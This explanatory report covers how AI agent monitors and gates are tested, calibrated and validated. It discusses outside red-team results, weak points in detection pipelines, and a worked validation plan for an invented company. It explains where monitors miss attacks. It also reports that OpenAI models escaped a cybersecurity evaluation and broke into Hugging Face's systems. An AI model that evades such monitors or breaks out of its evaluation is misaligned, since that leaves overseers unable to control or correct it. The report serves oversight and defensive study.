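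A monitor that ranks well can still be poorly calibrated. Of the 13 guards that Lek and colleagues tested, Qwen3Guard 8B was the best at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones, but seven others were better calibrated. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) reports the same pattern for a monitor that reads activations to predict when a language model will fall for shortcuts in physics problems. The version with the best AUROC had the worst calibration, with an ECE of 0.171 compared with 0.091 for a simpler monitor.

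A bad monitor can also have a low ECE. Hu tested six general-purpose language models as moderators alongside the guards. One of them, OLMo-2-7B, had nearly the lowest ECE of the six but missed 54% of harmful texts. Another, Llama-3.1-8B, had an ECE of 0.03 on harmful texts but 0.73 on harmless ones, because it confidently flagged 85% of the harmless texts.

Overconfidence is fairly easy to reduce. Temperature scaling, a standard method since a 2017 study by Guo and colleagues, converts each probability to log-odds, divides by a single number called the temperature and converts back. With a temperature of 6, a stated 99% becomes about 68%, while 50% stays at 50%. Hu fitted one temperature per general-purpose model on half the texts and tested it on the other half. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

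The correction doesn't change the order of the cases, so a monitor that blocks above 50% makes the same mistakes as before. An operator who blocks above 90% would have to move the threshold to keep the same decisions. The corrected probabilities also apply only when half the texts are harmful, as in Hu's mix.

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that retraining Llama Guard models to be less sensitive to wording also cut their ECE by 35% to 40% on one benchmark. But all of these figures come from judging text, so a company would have to measure calibration again on its agent's actions.

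### When the watched model changes

A probe depends on the activations of one model, and an update can change what those activations mean. A monitor that reads text can at least still read the new model's output.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two small open models, then ran the same probes, unchanged, after real updates to the models. After quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of tests. After fine-tuning, which trains the model further for a particular purpose, AUROC fell by that much in 43% to 54% of tests, and about one probe in seven ended up with an AUROC below 0.70.

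Over all the updates together, the damage depended on what the probe was looking for:

| Probe for | Tests where AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | Median change in AUROC | Median change in catch rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | 57% | −0.089 | −7 points |
| Harmful requests | 36% | −0.024 | −10 points |
| High-stakes situations | 21% | −0.014 | −12 points |
| Unsafe requests versus safe lookalikes | 8% | −0.005 | −3 points |

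For high-stakes situations, AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the catch rate at a strict threshold fell by 12 percentage points. An operator who tracked only AUROC after an update would miss most of this decline.

The information usually survives the update in a different form. When Duan retrained probes on the updated models, the probes typically recovered about 98% of the lost AUROC. Another repair takes less work and needs no labels. The operator runs the same prompts through the old and new models, works out how to convert the new activations into the old ones, and feeds the converted activations to the old probe. Duan tried this on 111 damaged probes, and it repaired all of them.

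However, Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, and neither result shows that its old threshold still works. The updates also kept each model's basic structure. A completely new model may have a different number of activations in each layer, in which case the old probe can't run.

A probe may stay confident after an update to the underlying model has made it inaccurate. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such updates by adding noise to the numbers that a toxicity classifier takes as input. The classifier's AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, no better than guessing, while its average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%. Confidence stayed high because a linear classifier's confidence depends on how far a case lies from the boundary between the two classes, and noise moves many cases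 to the wrong side without moving them closer to the boundary.

Duan's results are a better guide to how much damage a real update does. Sahoo and colleagues describe the noise that broke their classifier as a rotation of about one degree, but their formula adds random noise separately to each of 896 or more numbers, which would amount to a rotation of about 31 degrees.

Labels for live traffic arrive late or never, so Leong (2026) tried to detect trouble from a classifier's scores alone in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. The detector compares the most recent scores with an earlier sample and raises an alarm if their distribution has changed. It detected 87% of the changes in the test, on average within about 40 inputs when it compared 100 scores at a time. But most of the changes replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, so it was detecting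 a change in the prompts rather than a decline in the classifier's accuracy. Its false alarms also rose more than fivefold on mixed traffic like a real service's, unless Leong recalibrated it on similar traffic.

An operator can separate the two causes by running the same labelled cases through the old and new versions of the model. If the catch rate is lower on the new version, the update must be the cause.

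## Outside tests of company monitors: who may challenge them and what they can report

A monitor's developers and the teams whose agents it slows down gain from a test that makes it look good, much as JPMorgan's traders gained from a low risk figure. Outsiders may be more impartial, but like a bank's own validators, they should have expertise, independence and enough standing to get changes made. Several outside organisations with the expertise tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, and Anthropic changed its monitors in response. But the companies largely controlled who could test and what the public learned, and the new state laws on AI safety don't appear to require any tests of monitors.

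### Apollo's retest on attacks Anthropic had not seen

In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research tested Claude Code's gate by inserting harmful actions into records of real coding sessions and checking whether the gate would block them. The result therefore didn't depend on whether Claude would have tried such actions itself. Apollo then gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic strengthened the gate, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects.

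Apollo retested the new version on a held-out set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to. According to Anthropic, the gate now caught about half of the attacks it had missed before, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. Its miss rate across the shared and held-out attacks combined fell from 12% to 7%.

The held-out attacks provide nearly all the evidence that the gate improved, because the shared ones had influenced the new version. The shared attacks had also already succeeded once. A language model can give different verdicts on the same case, so even an unchanged gate would probably have caught some of them on a second try.

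Such variation affects a held-out set too, but there it works in both directions. Suppose the held-out set had 1,000 attacks and the gate first missed 12% of them:

| | Caught after the change | Missed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Missed before (120) | 60 | 60 |
| Caught before (880) | about 862 | about 18 |

The gate started catching 60 attacks it had missed before and stopped catching 18. If its verdicts had only varied at random, these numbers would have been about equal, so the difference points to a real improvement.

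In this example the final miss rate is 7.8%, slightly above the published 7%. The published figure includes the shared attacks, which Anthropic could study, so the gate may have done a little worse on new ones. Rounding could also explain the difference.

Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks Apollo used, so the gate's improvement could be due to chance. With 100 held-out attacks, the new version would have caught about six that the old one missed and missed about two that the old one caught. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time. With 1,000 attacks, chance would not be a plausible explanation. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for either version, so the gate may simply have become stricter.

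As Anthropic points out, the 7% also isn't the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed its attacks to find failures. The figure depends on what counts as a miss, too. In *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), Apollo Research asks whether a gate should step in when an agent introduces a risky change or only when the agent runs or publishes it. A gate that blocks only at the later point could prevent all the harm and still fail a test that requires a block at the earlier one.

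Apollo had the expertise, after several years of testing AI models before their release. It also had influence, since it reports that Anthropic implemented its recommendations. Its independence is harder to judge. Apollo protected the retest by keeping the held-out attacks to itself. But it sells Watcher, a product for overseeing AI agents, and plans to improve Watcher using what it learns from these tests. It is also looking for more monitor developers to work with, which might be harder if it gets a reputation for embarrassing them. But because it sells monitoring, it also benefits when people think existing monitors are weak, so its interests could lead it to either understate or overstate a monitor's weaknesses. Neither company says who paid for the pilot, and the error rates come only from Anthropic.

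Apollo plans to repeat such tests when a new version of a monitor comes out or when the models it watches become riskier. Each round will need some new attacks, because any that Apollo has shared with the developer no longer count as held out.

### Zero successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test its agents against prompt injections. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models.

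How low the true success rate must be depends on what counts as one independent test. Using the zero-failure bound, the 95% upper limits are:

| Assumption | Independent tests | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts are independent | 720 | 0.4% |
| Correlation of 0.5 between attempts at one scenario | about 131 | 2.3% |
| Ten attempts at one scenario tell no more than one | 72 | 4.1% |

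The middle row uses the formula for correlated judges, under which ten attempts with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent ones. The repeats mostly measure how consistent the model is, so the limit of about 4% is the one to use for judging how the agent will cope with a new kind of attack.

These limits are weak evidence about the gate, because the attacks rarely succeeded against the newest Claude models even without it. With all permission checks off, attackers succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, which is consistent with two successes in 2,160 attempts (720 for each of three models). At that rate, a gate that did nothing would still have had about a 52% chance of recording zero successes in 720 independent attempts.

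The test is more informative about OpenAI's coding agent. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access (about 137 of 720 attempts) and 5.83% with Auto-review (about 42 of 720). The Auto-review configuration therefore stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. But full access also removes the sandbox, so Auto-review may not account for the whole difference. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published the comparison.

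To measure how well the gate blocks harmful actions, a tester needs an agent that is already attempting them. Apollo simulated this by writing harmful actions into the session. Trajectory Labs could have paired Anthropic's gate with an older model that is easier to hijack, then counted how many of the model's harmful actions the gate blocked.

Trajectory Labs developed its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the models in the comparison. The attacks were therefore not tailored to any of the models tested, whereas a real attacker can practise on the current version. Within three weeks of Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that, by his account, works 80% of the time. Both results can be true, because the bound applies to scenarios like the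 72 in the test and Rehberger was free to look for something different.

### From a harmful action to a human decision

Apollo and Trajectory Labs tested gates. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), covers monitors that review the work of agents inside AI companies after it is done. GovAI knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about such monitors, and concluded that outsiders couldn't assess how well either company's system worked.

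Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer. The two figures can differ because later filters can discard flagged transcripts. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI objects that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. If employees flag the 20 most obvious of 1,000 harmful transcripts, a monitor that flags those 20 and 200 of the others catches everything the employees flagged but misses 78% of the harmful transcripts.

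GovAI recommends that companies:

1. report what share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment;
2. report what share of synthetic attacks the monitoring system sends to human review;
3. report what share of those attacks the reviewers then escalate;
4. report how long it takes to detect an attack;
5. make sure that the synthetic attacks resemble ones a real model might attempt.

The first three matter together because a harmful session has to get through every stage before anyone acts on it. Here is an invented example with 1,000 harmful sessions:

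| Stage | Share that gets through | Harmful sessions left |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor reads the session | 90% | 900 |
| The monitor flags it | 80% | 720 |
| The flag survives later filters | 50% | 360 |
| A reviewer escalates it | 70% | 252 |

The overall detection rate is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 25%. The company could truthfully announce that its monitor flags 80% of attacks, and most readers would greatly overestimate how many attacks the company detects. GovAI's second figure, which combines the monitor and the filters, would be 40%.

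In this example, the company would gain more from fixing the filters than from improving the monitor. Overall detection would rise only to 30% if the monitor flagged 95% of the harmful sessions it reads, but to 45% if 90% of correct flags survived the filters. However, looser filters would also send more harmless sessions to reviewers, and tired reviewers might escalate fewer of the harmful ones.

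Multiplying the rates works only if the company measures each one on the harmful cases that reach that stage. Coverage, for instance, has to be the share of harmful sessions that a monitor reads, which may differ greatly from the share of all sessions that it reads. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its traffic went unmonitored. Yet in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The monitors that read models' reasoning weren't running on that evaluation.

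*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) calculates from company figures that monitors on Anthropic's most-used internal platform flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50, or one in 2,000. If nearly all the flags are false alarms, good filters could discard the other transcripts without losing a harmful one. If the filters chose at random, a flagged harmful transcript would have a 0.05% chance of reaching a person. Anthropic has said that it did not extensively evaluate its summarising and human-review steps, so nobody outside the company can tell how close the filters come to either extreme.

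Pistillo and colleagues propose testing monitors and human reviewers together by planting known flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both. US airport security similarly adds images of fictitious weapons to screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories have to analyse samples whose results the testers already know. Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo, which would benefit from demand for such tests, but their point doesn't depend on who runs the tests. They found no published test of the human reviewers at any AI company.

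A planted-flaw test measures overall detection directly, without multiplying rates. It also takes up reviewers' time. If a company with the rates in the example planted 100 flaws, about 36 would reach reviewers. Anthropic's reviewers normally look at only 50 transcripts a week. Detecting 25 of the 100 flaws would still leave the true rate uncertain, between roughly 17% and 35%. Spreading the flaws over several months would disrupt reviewers less and make it harder for them to recognise a test. People who suspect a test tend to be more careful, which makes detection look better than it is.

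GovAI's fourth recommendation, on delay, may need to go further. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the flag three minutes later, but staff took another two and a half hours to stop the run. This response looks excellent if judged only by time to detection, so Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report the time until somebody has dealt with the problem. They also warn about surges in flags. If one incident produced 5,000 flags needing human review, reviewers working at Anthropic's usual pace would need 100 weeks, although a company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency.

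The fifth recommendation is the hardest to check, because nobody has many examples of a real model trying to sabotage its developer. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) keeps the agent, the monitor and the tasks the same and changes only how the attacks are generated, so any difference in the miss rate comes from the tester's choice of attacks. A company that reports a miss rate should therefore explain how it produced the attacks, and preferably report results for several methods.

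### Access, payment and the right to publish

Outsiders rarely get the access needed to plant flaws in a live system or check which sessions its monitors read. In March METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that an employee had spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing part of its internal monitoring and had found new vulnerabilities, some of which had since been fixed. In October, METR and Redwood Research published a similar exercise at OpenAI. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested successive versions of an internal Anthropic gate and found weaknesses in every one. Its findings led to a series of improvements.

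Charnock and colleagues recommend that such work be continuous, that outside evaluators have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and that they publish a detailed report at least every three months. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving independent evaluators this kind of access. Evaluators who stay long may become too friendly with the staff, so the paper suggests rotating them or having their colleagues outside the company review their findings.

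Evaluators also need independent funding. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators should have no significant commercial ties to the company they assess and should never be paid based on the outcome. Evaluations can be expensive. AI-assisted analysis alone cost METR and Redwood Research about $400,000 when they investigated the Hugging Face incident. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, which should help it stay independent as long as the money doesn't come from the companies it tests.

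A contract can take away even a well-funded evaluator's independence. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work. Charnock and colleagues propose allowing redactions only to protect sensitive information, and having evaluators say whether a redaction affects their conclusions. They also discuss exit clauses, which let a company block publication of the findings. These clauses might persuade more companies to take part, but they can make published results misleading. Suppose four testers each try 30 independent attacks on a gate that misses 5% of them. Each tester has a 21% chance of finding no misses, so there is a 62% chance that at least one of the four reports a perfect score. The company could then block the other three reports and publish only that one, which would mislead readers even though its numbers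 were correct.

The weakest point of outside testing is the evaluators' standing to challenge a company that won't fix a problem. Charnock and colleagues say that METR's public account of its work at Anthropic describes no formal procedure for cases where the company refuses to fix a serious problem. They suggest that evaluators take serious findings first to a named senior employee, then to the board or a similar body, and eventually to a government agency. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is such a body. It can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but had not asked for one when The Next Web wrote about the contractor chats.

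No outside tester of an AI monitor has power comparable to that of bank supervisors, who can examine a bank without being invited. The OCC keeps staff permanently on site at the largest US banks, and it was able to object when US Bank chose a validator whose main job was running the system being validated.

### What the state laws require

Three state laws give governments some power over the largest AI developers. None of the duties described below mentions monitors by name or sets a maximum error rate.

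**California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a safety framework. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. A company that relies on monitors to control its internal agents would probably discuss those monitors in the assessment, but this reporting duty doesn't require it to let anyone else test them.

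**New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An incident report may reveal that a monitor failed, but only after the harm has happened and somebody has noticed it.

Illinois's SB 315 comes closest. It requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess "the effectiveness of mitigations of catastrophic risks", according to a provision quoted by Charnock and colleagues. A monitor that watches for sabotage by internal agents is such a mitigation. The law also requires annual independent audits, starting in 2028 according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

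The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law, including its requirement to publish a framework. How closely the auditor examines a monitor will probably depend on what the developer has promised. If the framework says only that the developer monitors internal agents, the auditor might just confirm that a monitor exists. If it says that an outside tester measures overall detection every quarter on new attacks, the auditor can ask for the results, so developers may respond by promising less.

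California has also passed SB 813, a law on independent verification organisations. The law could increase the supply of qualified testers. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that existing and proposed laws mostly do not require outside assessment of how companies delegate the review of AI work to other AI systems.

The state laws also focus on catastrophic risks, so they are a poor fit for most of the harms a gate like Claude Code's is meant to prevent, such as a wrongly deleted branch or a leaked customer file, which are seldom catastrophic. A large customer may have more influence over those harms than a state government, because it can refuse to buy a coding agent until the vendor provides an outside test of the gate, along with the number of cases, the false-alarm rate and who paid for the test.

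## A validation and recalibration plan for one monitor, worked through with numbers

A customer that gets an outside test from its vendor still has to find out how the gate performs on the customer's own agents. The example here is an invented company that sells booking software to 400 clinics. Its coding agents take a million actions a month, and 100,000 of those actions go through a gate that its platform team built on a vendor's language model. The gate estimates the probability that each action is harmful. The company's figures are illustrative, but each step of its plan borrows from banking, statistics or AI evaluation.

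### Recording the gate and rating its importance

The company starts by entering the gate in an inventory. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (2023) wants a bank's inventory to compare each model's intended use with its actual use, and to list its limitations, any unresolved findings from validation and the people responsible for validating it. The gate's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
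|---|---|
| Monitor | Gate 3.2, on a fixed version of the vendor's model |
| Instructions | Version 14, with the full text |
| What it reads | The user's messages and the agent's actions, but not their results |
| Coverage | 100,000 of 1,000,000 actions a month; edits inside project folders skip it |
| Threshold | Blocks above a 1% probability of harm |
| Owner | Head of the platform team |
| Validator | A security engineer outside the platform team |
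| Approver | Chief risk officer |
| Open findings | Sometimes treats a vague request as consent |

OSFI's *Guideline E-23* (2025), the Canadian guidance, also tells institutions to keep retired models in the inventory for a reasonable period. If the company discovers in June that a leak happened in February, it can then look up which version of the gate allowed it.

The gate's materiality depends on what its errors would let an agent do. Nagaraj and Lee calculate expected harm by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius" (how far the harm spreads). One developer might lose two hours to a wrongly deleted branch, while 400 clinics might each lose two hours to a bad change to the live booking system. If the two errors are equally likely, the bad change has 400 times the expected harm. The gate decides on both kinds of action, so the company rates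 it by the more harmful kind and puts it in the top tier.

By OSFI's standard, the gate needs thorough validation even if backups would limit the damage. OSFI bases a model's rating on its inherent risk, before any controls, and doesn't expect the risk that remains after controls to determine how closely an institution oversees the model.

### Stating what the gate is for

According to the Federal Reserve, a clear statement of purpose helps developers choose their data and tests. Gao lists eight things that such a statement should settle for a monitor. For this gate they are:

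- **Target:** whether an action goes beyond what the user authorised.
- **Information:** the messages and actions that the gate, or any rival to it, may read.
- **Separation:** no user request may appear in both the development data and the test data.
- **Timing:** before the action runs.
- **Unit:** errors per action, not per task.
- **Comparison:** the company's existing fixed rules.
- **Calibration:** the labelled actions used to set the threshold.
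- **Cost:** the damage from each kind of error, plus the cost of running the gate.

If any of these changes, the old results apply only with a further assumption. For example, the company couldn't use evidence about coding agents alone to judge whether the gate can supervise an agent that pays invoices. The statement should also list exclusions. This gate is not meant to stop an agent that deliberately disguises its actions.

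### Choosing the test cases

The validator needs three sets of cases that the platform team has never seen:

- **Severe actions:** 300 independent attempts to send out patient records or destroy data that has no backup.
- **Overeager actions:** 200 real and invented cases in which an agent exceeds the user's request.
- **Harmless actions:** 2,000 ordinary ones, plus decoys that only look dangerous, such as deleting a temporary folder named "production".

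The company wants to be 95% confident that the gate misses fewer than 5% of severe actions. With 300 cases, it can accept up to eight misses. This is a strict standard, because a gate with a true miss rate of 3% would fail it 55% of the time. Fewer good gates would fail with a larger set, but only if the extra cases were independent.

*Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) studies AI agents that help validate bank models, and proposes crediting an agent only for faults that ordinary automatic checks miss. In a trial with scripted programs, one that only repeated the checks' findings scored three faults out of five but found neither of the two that the checks had missed.

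The same comparison is useful for a gate. Suppose the company's fixed rules block 120 of the 200 overeager actions and the gate blocks 160. The rules would have stopped 115 of those 160 anyway, so the gate stops 45 of the 80 actions that the rules let through. The company should keep both, since together they stop 165.

The validator should also check the test itself. Earlier versions of Ahmadi Achachlouei's evaluation contained nine defects even though each version passed all its own checks. The company could run its test on fake gates, including one that blocks everything, one that allows everything and one that decides at random. If any of them passes, the test needs repair.

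### Sampling real actions

Test cases can't show how often the gate errs in ordinary work, so reviewers also label real actions. They take a random sample from every score band, which US Bank's below-threshold tests did not do. Suppose a typical month looks like this, although the company doesn't know the numbers of harmful actions in advance:

| Probability of harm | Actions | Harmful | Reviewed each month | Harmful actions expected in a year's reviews |
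|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1% (blocked) | 2,000 | 80 | 200 | 96 |
| 0.1% to 1% (allowed) | 8,000 | 16 | 400 | about 10 |
| Below 0.1% (allowed) | 90,000 | 4 | 400 | 0.2 |

The gate misses 20 of the 100 harmful actions. At ten minutes each, the 1,000 reviews take 167 hours a month, about one full-time job.

The company can learn little about the misses from one month of reviews. There is a 45% chance that the 400 actions from the middle band include no harmful ones. After a year, reviewers would probably have found about ten, which would put the number of misses in that band between 8 and 31 a month. In the lowest band they would probably have found none, but there could still be up to 56 misses a month. The company therefore can't rely on live sampling alone, and must also use the invented cases to look for harmful actions that score very low.

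### Naming who can refuse a release

OSFI distinguishes between a model's owners, its reviewers and those who approve its use. The Prudential Regulation Authority says validators also need access to the board to raise concerns. In this plan, the validator recommends and the chief risk officer decides. Engineering managers whose agents the gate slows down can propose changes but have no vote. The company also writes down the pass marks before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, when the gate misses nine severe actions, somebody may argue for a pass mark that allows nine.

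### Setting the threshold from costs

If an action has probability p of being harmful, allowing it has an expected cost of p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a miss. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_block, where C_block is the cost of a wrong block. Blocking is cheaper when

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss).

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to Elkan, whose *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* also explains how to avoid assigning costs that make no economic sense.

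The company estimates that a wrong block wastes $5 of a developer's time and that an average miss costs $495. The threshold is therefore 5/(5 + 495), or 1%. In the typical month, 1,920 wrong blocks and 20 misses cost $19,500. Without the gate, the 100 harmful actions would cost $49,500. The gate therefore saves $30,000 a month, before subtracting the $10,000 spent on reviewing the sample at $60 an hour.

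An average can be misleading when some misses are far more expensive than others. The company can set a separate threshold for each kind of action:

| Action | Wrong block | Miss | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a branch that somebody can restore | $5 | $45 | 10% |
| Ordinary command | $5 | $495 | 1% |
| Sending patient records outside the company | $5 | $100,000 | 0.005% |

The last threshold is too low to be practical. It corresponds to one harmful action in 20,000, so the company would have to label about 200,000 such actions to find ten harmful ones and check that the gate's probabilities were right. Removing the agents' access to patient records would be better. Nagaraj and Lee likewise argue that nothing can substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible.

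For ordinary commands, the probabilities need to be accurate only near the 1% threshold. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that the order of the scores is enough to decide every case further away. To check the probabilities near the threshold, reviewers could label 1,000 actions that score close to 1%. If ten were harmful, the true rate would probably lie between 0.5% and 1.8%. That range is wide, but mistakes near the threshold cost little. Blocking an action with a true 0.5% chance of harm costs only about $2.50 more than allowing it.

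If the gate's scores aren't probabilities, the company can use another method from *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* and try many thresholds on labelled cases, then choose the one with the lowest total cost. It would have to weight the cases so that harmful actions are as rare as in real use.

The threshold also shows a team's actual cost ratio. A team that blocks only above 5% is acting as if a miss were just 19 times as bad as a wrong block. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) recommends that banks write down this ratio for their fraud models, keep a record of every version and have people outside the model's team approve it. It says banks tend to underestimate the harm of declining an honest customer, because fraud losses appear in the accounts and lost goodwill doesn't. A team that sets its own ratio for a gate will probably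 make the opposite mistake and underestimate the harm of misses, because it hears mostly about wrong blocks.

### Recalibrating for a different base rate

The 1% threshold works only if the probabilities are accurate for the company's live traffic. Suppose the platform team calibrated the gate on a dataset that included many past incidents, so 1% of its actions were harmful. The sample of real actions suggests the base rate is now about 0.1%.

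The company can correct for this without retraining the gate. It converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), and multiplies them by the new base-rate odds divided by the old ones:

new odds = old odds × (0.001/0.999) / (0.01/0.99) ≈ old odds × 0.099.

A score of 30% has odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.429. The new odds are about 0.042, a probability of about 4%. The gate still blocks the action, but a reviewer should now expect about one in 25 such actions to be harmful instead of nearly one in three.

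The company could also leave the scores uncorrected and move the threshold, as *Classifier Calibration* (2021) explains. Blocking actions with uncorrected scores above 9.3% stops the same actions as blocking those with corrected scores above 1%. If the company kept blocking uncorrected scores above 1%, it would stop actions with as little as a 0.1% chance of harm. Blocking one of those would cost $5 and prevent about 50 cents of expected damage.

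This correction assumes that harmful actions have become rarer, but that harmful and harmless actions otherwise look the same as before. If agents start attempting a kind of harm that the gate rarely detects, such as the file deletions in Ji and colleagues' test, adjusting every score by the same factor won't help.

The new base rate is also only an estimate. If the true rate is 0.2%, the uncorrected threshold should be 4.8% instead of 9.3%. A lower base rate makes the gate more permissive, and reviewers may be finding fewer harmful actions only because they are missing more of them, so the change should require the chief risk officer's approval.

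### Checking whether the scores have drifted

Labels take time, so banks also watch for changes in the scores themselves. As du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, explain, a bank may have to wait 12 months to learn which borrowers have defaulted. Meanwhile it can check whether its current customers resemble the ones it used to build the model. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). The bank divides customers or scores into bands and adds up, over all the bands,

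(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

Here is the calculation for a month in which the gate's scores have risen:

| Probability of harm | Old share | New share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 90% | 80% | 0.0118 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 8% | 14% | 0.0336 |
| Above 1% | 2% | 6% | 0.0439 |

The index is 0.089. By convention, anything below 0.1 means no substantial change and 0.25 or more means a substantial one, so 0.089 would not trigger an alarm. But the riskiest band has tripled, and the gate now blocks 6,000 actions a month instead of 2,000.

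The usual limits don't depend on sample size. With 100,000 independent actions, chance alone would push the index above 0.00006 only about one month in 20, so 0.089 is certainly a real change. But replacing the limits with a significance test can flag changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a group's share rises from 50% to 50.5% in a sample of 100,000, and a standard test rejects the hypothesis of no change.

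They also discuss the largest relative change in any band, a simpler measure that suits gates better. In the table, the three bands changed by 11%, 75% and 200%. If the company had set its alarm at 50%, it would have investigated. The bands mustn't be too small, since a few extra actions can double a tiny one.

No drift measure shows why the scores moved. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new lender that checks every customer's credit record. A model that counts such checks will rate everyone as riskier, though nobody's risk has changed. A new deployment tool could similarly raise the gate's scores for harmless commands. To check whether this has happened, reviewers could label 600 of the 6,000 blocked actions. If 24 are harmful, the share of blocked actions that are harmful is still 4%, and the gate is stopping about 240 harmful actions a month instead of 80. If only eight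 are harmful, the gate is still stopping about 80, and the company is paying $20,000 a month for about 4,000 extra wrong blocks.

Stable scores don't prove that the gate still works, either. If agents began leaking data in a way the gate scored as safe, 20 more misses among the 90,000 lowest-scoring actions would barely change the index.

### Checking a detector that has no labels

Now suppose the company adds an anomaly detector that flags the most unusual 1% of actions, and nobody labels any of them. The validator can still check that the detector runs, receives every action it should, gives the same action the same score each time, and flags strange actions that the validator plants. The validator can also track the detector's scores for drift.

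If the company knows that about 0.1% of actions are harmful, it can estimate the detector's false-alarm rate. The detector flags 1,000 of 100,000 actions, and at most 100 of those can be harmful. It therefore flags at least 900 of the 99,900 harmless actions, so its false-alarm rate is between 0.9% and 1.0%.

The miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 100%, because the detector might flag all 100 harmful actions or none of them. The share of its alarms that are correct could be anywhere from zero to 10%. The company also can't check whether a higher anomaly score means a higher chance of harm. Labelling some flagged actions would show how many alarms are correct, but estimating the miss rate would also require labelling a sample of actions that the detector didn't flag.

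### Changes that call for revalidation

A fixed date for the next validation isn't enough, because one change can make the old results obsolete overnight. OSFI wants institutions to review a model's risk rating after a trigger event, such as a fall in performance or a material change in the model's use, data or infrastructure. For the gate, the triggers would include:

| What changes | Example | What to repeat |
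|---|---|---|
| The monitor's model or instructions | The vendor retires the old model | All three test sets, then a parallel run |
| The agent's model | The new version attempts longer tasks | Overeager cases produced by the new agent, and extra sampling |
| Tools or access | Agents can now change live servers | The materiality rating, the coverage check and new cases for that tool |
| Policy | Agents may now push code to the main branch | The labels on old cases, then the tests |

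A monitor that reads the agent's activations, called a probe, needs stricter rules. Duan recommends revalidating probes by default every time developers fine-tune the model they read, and running a quick check every time developers compress it to save memory.

Small changes can add up without setting off any trigger. Suppose the team edits the gate's instructions every month, and each edit raises the miss rate by one percentage point. If the company tolerates a rise of two points per change, every edit passes, but the miss rate climbs from 20% to 32% in a year. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to test for material changes that build up over time in models that adapt by themselves. The company can guard against slow decline by comparing each new version with the last one that passed a full validation, as well as with last month's version.

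### Running the old and new gates together

When the platform team has a new version ready, the company runs both versions on the same live actions for a month, but only the old version's decisions take effect. Bank supervisors recommended this method, called parallel outcomes analysis, in 2011, and the Prudential Regulation Authority still expects it.

Reviewers need to label only the actions on which the two versions disagree. Where the versions agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so those actions can't make one better than the other. Suppose they disagree on 1,300 of the 100,000 actions:

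| | Actions | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old blocks, new allows | 900 | 9 | 891 |
| Old allows, new blocks | 400 | 16 | 384 |

The new version would catch seven more harmful actions a month and wrongly block 507 fewer harmless ones. At the company's costs, that would save $6,000 a month. The fall in wrong blocks is certainly real, but the extra catches are less certain, because chance alone would split 25 harmful actions 16 to 9 or more unevenly about 23% of the time.

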